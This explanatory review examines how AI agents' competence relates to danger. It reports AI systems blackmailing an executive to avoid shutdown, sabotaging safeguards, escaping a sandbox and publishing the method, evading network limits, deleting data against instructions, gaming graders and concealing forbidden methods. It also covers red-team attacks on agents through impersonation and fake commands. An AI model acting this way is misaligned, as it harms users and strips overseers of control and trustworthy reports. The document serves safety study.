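Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The correlation was about 0.10. A caption in the paper links higher ratings to more use of forbidden tools, but the main text links them to less. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with only 12 models a correlation that close to zero could easily be chance.

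This is weak evidence that capability and propensity are unrelated. LMArena ratings measure how much people like a chatbot's answers, which is a poor measure of skill at long tasks. Comparisons within model families are mixed. The larger version of Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure less often than the smaller one (55.4% against 66.5%), but without pressure Gemini 2.5 Pro used forbidden tools ten times as often as the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary work, where the permitted tools usually function and agents rarely receive 12 messages of increasing pressure.

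### Similar skill, different restraint

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned eight models a criminal role and a crime to commit, such as a theft, a kidnapping or a prison break, and measured how much more harm the models did than the crime required.

The crimes take place in a text simulation with 11 settings, including a hospital, a ship and a vault. The model being tested directs a team of up to four people. A second model judges how likely each action is to succeed, and a third updates the simulated world, in which guards and police investigate and make arrests. The instructions tell all the models that they are in a simulation. Each of the eight tested models attempted each of 40 crimes three times.

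The researchers call excess harm "over-harm". A theft requires no force or damage, so any serious amount of either counts as over-harm. A robbery allows threats but not killing. A keyword program grades the force and damage in the model's own description of its actions, so the grade doesn't depend on whether the action works. The researchers checked all 390 turns the program flagged and agreed with the program on 94.3% of them.

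The clearest comparison is between two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average chance of at least partial success on each step was almost the same, at 85.2% and 84.2%, but Haiku did excess harm in 22 of its 120 runs (18.3%) and Sonnet in 6 of 120 (5.0%). Across all eight models, excess harm had practically no correlation with success per step (−0.02). Together, the models did excess harm in 133 of 960 runs, including 26 that involved lethal force or catastrophic destruction.

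The two Claude models were less evenly matched than this suggests. Haiku completed the whole crime in 62.2% of its runs and Sonnet in only 14.2%. Some of that gap may come from restraint, since a model that holds back will sometimes pass up a winning move, but Haiku may also have been better at carrying out the crime. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between whole crimes completed and excess harm is about 0.33, which with so few models is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

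Tang and colleagues conclude that developers should measure dangerous capability and dangerous propensity separately, and their results support that even with this caveat. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest success rate per step of the eight models but the highest rate of excess harm, so its low success rate was a poor guide to its safety.

### One developer's models over time

Both experiments compare models from different companies, whose training methods differ so much that the differences could hide an effect of capability. Comparing successive models from one company removes some of that variation, and Anthropic publishes the most detail about its own models.

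Before releasing a model, Anthropic has another model test it in about 2,300 sessions, based on roughly 1,150 scenarios. The testing model sets up each situation, plays the user and can invent the results of the tested model's actions. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen qualities, such as deception and willingness to help with misuse.

By this kind of measure, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.6 about as well behaved overall as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although some forms of misbehaviour increased. Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6 at research and engineering, and much better behaved. Anthropic found that it showed less than half as much behaviour related to deception, and that simulated attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often. It also cheated slightly less than any earlier Claude model on programming tasks that cannot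 be solved honestly.

In some tests, however, Mythos Preview behaved worse than earlier models. When outside testers started it in the middle of a session in which it had apparently begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. In a competitive business simulation, early versions of Mythos Preview told to pursue only a given goal acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6.

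Later models did not improve steadily either. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It helped with misuse more readily than Opus 5 but ignored explicit constraints less often, so which of the two behaves better depends partly on which fault one considers worse.

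Training mistakes explain some of this unevenness. Anthropic accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details in some training environments, and related cheating then appeared in environments that had not been part of that training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training. The model's capability did not cause the fault, but the model had to be able to guess login details to be rewarded for it.

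### What the tests missed

Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used scored better than Opus 4.6 on tests that measured only the propensity to misbehave. Yet Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used the model, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a particular evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Another version came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then made sure that the answer it submitted wasn't suspiciously accurate. Anthropic attributes the added risk to greater capability and new uses, not to worse inclinations.

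Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The tests missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because it appeared in long sessions that the investigator model could not easily imitate.

Another reason was rarity, since Anthropic saw attempts to conceal a violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If an agent does something once in 100,000 interactions, the chance of seeing it in 2,300 interactions is about 2%. A company whose staff and customers run the model millions of times will see it regularly.

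During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. A more skilled model that tried equally often could succeed at most about five times as often. If attempts fell by more than 80%, there would be fewer breaches than before even if every attempt succeeded, as long as the number of episodes stayed the same.

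The argument that danger depends mainly on competence is strongest where harmful attempts still very rarely succeed. If one attempt in 10,000 works, greater skill could increase the harm by a far larger factor than better behaviour has reduced it between any two recent generations of agents.

### From 96 blackmail attempts to none

The largest improvement on record is in an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Models were given control of a fictional firm's email account, where they could learn that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. By 2026, Anthropic's later models did not resort to blackmail in any run.

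This counts against the idea that capable models inevitably act against people who threaten them, because the later models were much more capable. It is weaker evidence about how those models would act in a real firm, since the scenario became famous and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was considering, without saying so, whether it was in a test. These signs appeared in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

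A model that scores zero may also still misbehave at a low rate. If a model resorted to blackmail in 3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no blackmail in 100 runs. A 3% risk might seem remote for an assistant that handles one person's email, but millions of assistants would face similar situations.

### Whether failures follow a goal

The evidence so far concerns how often models misbehave, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's failures resemble one another. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it attempts a task, while a "hot mess" should fail in varied ways that serve no particular goal.

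They gave the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence":

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variance on each question divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all of the error comes from variation between them.

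Suppose the right answer is 100, and a model answers 112 in half its runs and 104 in the other half. Its average is 108, so bias² is 8² = 64. Each answer is 4 away from the average, so the variance is 4² = 16. The error is 64 + 16 = 80, and error-incoherence is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%.

A better model answers 105 half the time and 99 the other half. Its average is 102, so bias² is 4, the variance is 9 and the error is 13. Its error-incoherence is 9 ÷ 13, or 69%. The better model's answers are closer to the truth and scatter less, yet its error-incoherence is more than three times as high because its bias² shrank faster than its variance. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when a model becomes less erratic.

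Because multiple-choice answers are not numbers, the researchers compared sets of probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much they differ. Two other measures gave similar results. For programming tasks, they compared the software tests each attempt passed with a perfect result, in which every test passes.

The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The researchers also used SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, and a set of questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

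In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues tested whether this was only because hard questions take longer and produce more scattered errors. They split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, and the longer attempts were still much more incoherent, despite similar accuracy.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models were quicker to learn where the target was than to learn to move towards it reliably.

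Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If the better model in the example averaged nine answers, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 69% to 20%. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

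Hägele and colleagues expect future failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, a more capable agent is less likely to carry out a long hostile plan than its skill would suggest. Much of the remaining harm would be accidental, and making agents more reliable would help prevent it.

### How far the hot mess extends

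The measure works poorly for harm that is rare but purposeful. For example, an agent might break into a company in one run out of ten. If a break-in scores 1 and good behaviour, the right answer, scores 0, the average is 0.1. Bias² is then 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is 90%. In general, this share rises as misconduct becomes rarer. The agent therefore counts as a hot mess even if it plans and acts with perfect consistency in the run with the break-in.

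The agents in July fit this description. Some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but those that took part pursued the same aim for days. Inconsistency between runs offers protection if a plan needs every agent to cooperate, but it offers very little if the plan needs only a minority.

Bias on these benchmarks is also weak evidence of misalignment. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry rather than a rival goal.

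The researchers acknowledge another limit. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was not meaningful in their tasks. Where the reward is faulty, they worry that this gap will dominate the error, because capable models will remove the other sources of error. Their tasks leave out the kind of faulty rewards that led to the July incident.

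It is also unclear how well results from these models apply to current agents, which are much stronger and work for far longer. Small errors can build up over a longer task, which supports the paper's prediction, but a better agent may notice and repair them. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview caught wrong conclusions from other agents it was directing and followed up until it had good reason to be confident. During training, however, it sometimes repeated a failed action hundreds of times despite growing evidence that the action could not work. Current agents evidently both correct errors and persist in them, and benchmark questions put to 2025 models cannot establish which is more common.

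### Faulty rewards and stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which predates today's language-model agents, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with faulty rewards in four simulated settings. They varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger networks or training them for longer. More capable agents often earned a higher reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted.

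In one setting, the agent drives a car that has to join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks joined the traffic, but those with larger networks stopped the car before the junction, because one stationary car lowers the average speed less than a merging car that slows everyone behind it. In some settings, a modest increase in capability abruptly switched the agent from acceptable behaviour to exploiting the reward.

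This is the clearest experimental case of greater capability making behaviour worse while everything else stays the same. The reward was faulty from the start, and the weaker agents were safe only because they had not found the exploit. However, these agents had no information about what the designers wanted beyond the reward itself, whereas a language model has usually learned from its training text that motorways are meant to get people somewhere.

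### Incompetent or misaligned?

That knowledge makes it harder to classify a language-model agent that games its grader. The agent fails at the user's task, which looks like incompetence, but succeeds by the grader's criteria. Competence is how well an agent achieves its goals, so whether this agent is competent depends on what it was trying to do.

A bookkeeper who can't make two columns agree might change a figure until they do. She is incompetent if she believes this is what balancing the books means, but dishonest if she knows better. Being unable to find the real mistake doesn't excuse the dishonesty.

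Agents often seem to register that they are breaking a rule. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions, it regularly found patterns associated with rule-breaking and concealment, even where the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. This shows that the model registered the violation, but not that it weighed the rule and decided to break it, as a person might.

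A more practical way to test whether an agent misbehaves because it lacks skill is to change its instructions. Anthropic gave models computer tasks that could not be done as requested, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The right response was to tell the user, but some models wrote a new email and forwarded that. Mythos Preview did this less when its instructions discouraged it. If adding one sentence is enough to produce the right behaviour, the agent already had the necessary skill. An agent that keeps misbehaving may still have the skill, because training can make a habit too strong for an instruction to override. During Mythos Preview's training, prompts that asked it not to evade restrictions did not always work.

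In many cases, a lack of skill gives the agent a reason to cheat, and misalignment determines whether it cheats or admits that it is stuck. Greater skill therefore gives an agent fewer reasons to cheat but makes its cheating more likely to succeed. In an invented example, a weaker agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and tries to cheat on half of the rest. One attempt in ten works, so it makes 20 attempts and succeeds twice. A stronger agent solves 90 of 100 tasks honestly and also tries to cheat on half of the rest, but four attempts in five work, so it makes five attempts and succeeds four times. A developer who counted attempts would report a fourfold improvement, but users would receive twice as much falsified work.

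## Harm from agents that are not competent enough

Agents also cause harm by mistake, and more competent agents should make fewer mistakes. This is the main counterexample to the claim that agents become more dangerous as they become more competent. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists the deletion among several failures of systems that had looked capable in internal tests. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal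 ordered Air Canada to pay damages and rejected its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was hardly an agent, but its mistake cost money because the customer relied on its answer.

### Four parts of reliability

Accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right, is a poor measure of the harm its failures cause, because a misfiled document and a deleted database each count as one failure. At Princeton, Rabanser and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions with 12 metrics.

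| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Failing tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
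| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its user can't tell which results to check.

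The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the common pattern for agents as one where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

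### Two agents that are right 60% of the time

The study measures the consistency of outcomes on each task with a short formula, in which *p* is the share of runs that succeed:

Outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average result over all tasks.

In an invented example, two agents each handle ten kinds of refund request, with five runs per kind. Agent A gets six kinds right every time and the other four wrong every time. Agent B gets every kind right in three runs out of five. Both are right in 30 of 50 runs, an accuracy of 60%. Agent A's consistency is 1, while agent B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

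After some testing, a company could use agent A by sending the four kinds of request it gets wrong to human staff. This would not work with agent B, because any request might fail. Yet agent B is more capable, since it got each of the ten kinds right at least once and agent A managed only six. Someone who wanted to misuse an agent, and could retry until something worked, would choose agent B.

Consistency does not make an agent harmless either. Until somebody noticed the problem, agent A would wrong every customer who made one of the four difficult requests. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

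### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

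Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the data's format. They asked the agents how confident they were in their results, and used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

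Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online record of results, likewise shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The team also corrected two faults in its earlier work. The old consistency formula had given a score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all, and some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a stored file or on public websites.

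The tracker's leaderboard suggests that accuracy and reliability are more closely related than the headline finding implies. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, and the rank correlation across all 15 agents is about 0.88. The first-place agent's error rate is 70% lower than the last-place agent's (25.4% compared with 83.3%), and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller (0.13 compared with 0.31). Reliability does lag behind accuracy, but a chart of the raw scores exaggerates the lag because even the weakest agents cope with failing tools almost perfectly and have little room to improve there.

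The safety results are good evidence that competence reduces accidents. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, and the four most accurate did so in between 1% and 6%. But one of those four had nearly the same average severity per violation as the least accurate agent, although that average is uncertain because it is based on so few violations. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

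In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also think that how autonomous agents fail in high-stakes work will matter until their accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that makes 10,000 payments without review gets 100 wrong at 99% accuracy and 10 wrong at 99.9%.

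### Nearly five hours at 50%, 27 minutes at 80%

Time horizons show a similar gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had published, 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate on METR's original set of tasks. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model had improved on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

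The gap between the 50% and 80% figures is too wide for random slips to explain. If the agent had the same small chance of a fatal slip in every minute's worth of work, and finished half of all tasks that take 289 minutes, it would finish 80% of those that take about 93 minutes (289 × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). The measured task length for 80% success is less than a third of that, so the agent must have failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length. A user who has watched it complete an afternoon's work can't safely assume that it will get a half-hour job right.

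Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon further. On METR's fitted curve, each halving of a task's length multiplies this agent's odds of success by about 1.5. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about seven minutes at a 90% success rate and seven seconds at 99%. The seven-second figure is unreliable, since a few faulty tasks could keep any agent below 99%. The 50% horizon is uncertain too, because the original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) later raised the number of these long tasks to 31 and the total number of tasks from 170 to 228.

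Someone who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs the horizon at 99% or higher, not the one at 50%.

### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they have wide permissions and many people can talk to them. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account, unrestricted command-line access and the ability to rewrite its own instructions. Two agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four used Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents, and the paper describes 11 case studies and several failed attacks.

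Some failures happened without an attacker. One agent, whose owner had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered. Another agent, Ash, was asked to put a timestamp in a file and watch the file for changes. It started two background programs that would never stop, then reported that the setup was complete.

In the most destructive accident, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. The researcher kept pressing and twice approved a more drastic solution, so Ash wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

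Other researchers used deception. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. A researcher also changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed the trick because his account number had not changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted him as its owner and deleted its memory and instruction files when he told it to.

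The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request disguised with fake system commands and similar tricks. But when a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, even though both ran on the same model.

Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that can happen, so their results don't show how common those failures are. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns owners not to let strangers talk to an agent. An owner who followed that advice would avoid many of these attacks, though not the repeated emails or the endless programs.

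### Lack of skill, loose permissions or an outsider

Most of these failures have more than one cause.

| Failure | What the agent got wrong | What permissions or design allowed | Outsider's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deletion | Acted against a clear instruction | Deleting live data | None |
| Air Canada's advice | Gave the wrong policy without any sign of doubt | Advising customers without checking the official policy | None |
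| Ash's endless programs | Set no end to a short task | Unrestricted use of the command line | An odd request |
| Ash's wiped mail setup | Assumed this would delete the message | Erasing its mail setup, with no tool to delete one email | Persistent pressure |
| Jarvis's disclosure | Overlooked the number inside the email | Showing the owner's email to other people | A false pretext |
| Ash's deleted files | Trusted a display name | Obeying an owner whose identity nothing verified | Impersonation |

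Lack of skill mostly explains the Air Canada case and the programs that ran endlessly. In the other cases, tighter permissions would have prevented the harm more reliably than a better agent. If Replit's assistant had been able to read the live database but not change it, the same mistake would have produced only an error message. The assistant's action may not have been a mistake at all, if it understood the instruction and disobeyed it to finish its task.

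Harm from manipulation is harder to attribute to incompetence. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, so it cannot reliably identify who is giving it orders. If they are right, greater competence will make an agent harder to manipulate but won't rule manipulation out. The owner would still need a check outside the model, such as a login that someone can't fake by changing their display name.

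### The hypothesis of a dangerous middle

Accidental harm may be greatest at middling competence, when people trust an agent more than they should. People would not give important work to a useless agent, and a perfect agent would make no mistakes.

A simple model shows where the peak would be. Let *s* be the share of tasks an agent gets right, and suppose people leave a share *s*ᵏ of its work unchecked, where a larger *k* means more cautious people. The share of tasks that end in an unchecked failure is then:

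Unchecked failures = *s*ᵏ × (1 − *s*)

The share of tasks that end in an unchecked failure is zero if the agent always fails or never fails, and it is highest when *s* = *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). If *k* is 1, the peak is at 50% accuracy, where a quarter of all tasks end in an unchecked failure. If *k* is 9, the peak is at 90% accuracy, where the share is about 4%. More caution (a higher *k*) therefore lowers the peak but moves it to more capable agents, so the most dangerous level of competence may be one that most people would call good.

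The model leaves out growth in the number of tasks, which could remove the peak. Accidental harm falls only if error rates fall faster than the combined growth in the amount and importance of unchecked work. If people hand over ten times as much unchecked work each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the number of failures stays the same, because 1,000 tasks at a 10% error rate produce 100 failures and so do 100,000 tasks at 0.1%. If those tasks also become more important as trust grows, the harm keeps rising.

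A direct test of the hypothesis would require accident counts for agents of different skill doing comparable work, which none of these studies provides. The leaderboard offers some indirect support. The lowest score for outcome consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, better than ten of the others, because it fails so consistently. Part of this pattern comes from the formula, which gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. Even so, people have much more trouble judging an agent that succeeds half the time than one that nearly always fails, which they soon learn not to rely on.

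A more accurate agent's confidence is not necessarily a better guide to when it is wrong. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 for discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its mistakes. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so a user who checked only the agent's low-confidence results would miss many of its mistakes. Hot Mess found that failures on hard tasks tend to be inconsistent, which suggests that a few trial runs won't reveal them either.

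People can also misjudge an agent by generalising from what it does well. According to METR (2026), time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and operate it than for software and research tasks, partly because agents see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An agent that writes excellent software may be only middling at using a booking website, so it can be dangerous to trust it with bookings because it codes well.

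The hypothesis is weak where it assumes that people trust agents more when the agents are more skilled. Air Canada's customer had no record of the chatbot's accuracy and trusted it because it was on the airline's website. A company can also give a poor agent dangerous permissions through carelessness or to save money, in which case the weakest agents may do the most harm. The hypothesis fits best where people try an agent out first and extend its permissions as it succeeds.

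### Learning a task before learning to do it safely

Even a highly skilled agent may be unsafe, because it can become competent at a task before it can do it safely. For example, an agent can delete old records from a database with one command, but it would have to understand the whole company to know that another department still uses them. During training, a grader can immediately check whether the command worked, but the harm to the other department may appear weeks later, when no grader is checking for it.

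Shapira and colleagues saw this gap in their agents, which they assessed on a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, and one at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The OpenClaw agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, with only a level 2 understanding. The agent Mira ran on one of the strongest models then available, but it still carried out file commands for someone with no authority over it.

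An agent that can do more also needs more skill to act safely. An agent that edits one file has to understand that file, while one that reconfigures a network has to foresee the effects on everyone who uses it. An agent's abilities and judgement can therefore both improve while its judgement falls further short of what its work demands. Shapira and colleagues warn that this may happen if developers make agents more capable without fixing their underlying limitations.

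Violations became less frequent in the Princeton results, which shows that the gap can also narrow. Safety and calibration improved more than consistency did, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained recent models for them, although companies keep their training details secret. The tests measured whether agents obeyed rules set in advance, such as verifying a customer's identity. In ordinary use, an agent also has to avoid harm that nobody thought to forbid, such as wiping its owner's mail setup to delete one message.

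## How growing competence changes what agents are allowed to do

People tend to give more competent agents harder tasks, wider access and less review, so competence can raise the danger indirectly. An agent that becomes more skilled and behaves no worse than before may still do more harm, because its owner now trusts it with more.

An accident in February 2026 shows how an agent can earn wider access in a test too small to reveal its faults. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had run an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She then connected it to her real email account and told it to suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction apparently dropped out when the agent condensed the mail to fit its working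 memory. The agent started deleting messages, and Yue, who couldn't stop it from her phone, had to run to her computer.

### The skilled mountain guide

In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger. People hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide's skill gets them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs. This wider scope "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

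Anthropic gives three reasons why the comparison fits. A more capable model can cause greater harm when it acts on bad intentions or on a dangerous misunderstanding of a request. Its work is often hard for an average user to follow, so casual supervision catches less. And because it can work productively with more autonomy and more powerful tools, users have an incentive to watch it less closely.

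A more competent model can do greater harm and is harder to supervise, so it would be riskier even if nobody gave it any new access. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of one model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model got onto the open internet and emailed the researcher. Then, unasked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which a weaker model could not have done because it would have had no method to publish.

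The incentive to watch a reliable agent less closely has an effect only when people act on it, as Anthropic's own staff did. They found the model unusually reliable, so they often gave it more powerful tools than earlier models had and checked in with it less frequently. Anthropic does not say how large these changes were.

Anthropic let staff use earlier models as agents as soon as checks during training looked satisfactory, but it introduced a 24-hour testing period for Mythos Preview because of the model's jump in capability. It also did not let the model manage access controls, and only a small group of customers outside the company could use it. Greater competence thus led to wider access in some places and narrower in others.

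### Whether the comparison holds

The guide comparison shows that a more careful agent *can* be more dangerous, but not that Mythos Preview is. A guide who is twice as careful, on climbs that are only slightly harder, brings more clients home. Risk rises only if exposure, meaning how much an agent does and how much damage it could do, grows faster than care. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* takes the comparison to mean that caution and capability "tend to cancel each other out". That would leave the risk roughly unchanged, but Anthropic believes it rose.

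Waymo extended the range of its driverless taxis as they proved reliable, which suggests that greater exposure need not outweigh gains in reliability. But Waymo could measure crashes per mile before it opened in a new city. A company that widens an AI agent's access often has no comparable measure, especially for misconduct as rare as Anthropic found.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the comparison altogether because it treats software as a person and makes the risk look like something adventurous clients choose. They think people are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine and partly the plane itself.

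This objection is about who bears the risk, so it does not affect the reasoning about the size of the risk. A better plane can also be more dangerous if the airline flies it through worse weather. But consent does affect how far exposure is likely to grow. Clients who hire a guide are risking their own lives, while a company that gives an agent more access may endanger customers who never agreed to it and whose losses the company does not pay for.

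### How much better behaviour must get

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition that exposure must grow faster than care, using the formula for expected deliberate harm. Suppose a new agent attempts harm half as often per run as the old one, but people run it three times as much, and each success does twice the damage because the agent has wider access. One attempt in 100 succeeds, as before.

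| | Old agent | New agent | New agent, if harm is to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Attempts per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Successes | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

Expected harm triples (½ × 3 × 2). To keep it level, the chance of an attempt would have to fall to a sixth of its original value. The table leaves out the direct effect of skill. If the new agent's attempts also succeeded twice as often, the chance of an attempt would have to fall to a twelfth.

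The same arithmetic applies to accidents, except that greater skill makes them less likely on each run. Suppose the old agent does a million runs and makes a harmful error once in every 1,000, and each error costs $100. Its 1,000 errors cost $100,000. The new agent errs only once in 4,000 runs, but it does three million runs and each error costs $200. Its 750 errors cost $150,000, which is 50% more. To keep the harm at $100,000, the new agent would have to err only once in 6,000 runs.

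Total harm can rise while harm per run stays the same. In the table, both agents do an average of 10 cents of harm per run, so a user deciding whether to start one more run has no reason to think that anything has got worse. The total rises because people use agents more, and the old agent would also have caused $300,000 of harm if people had run it three million times. Whether to blame the new agent for the increase depends on whether its skill attracted the extra use.

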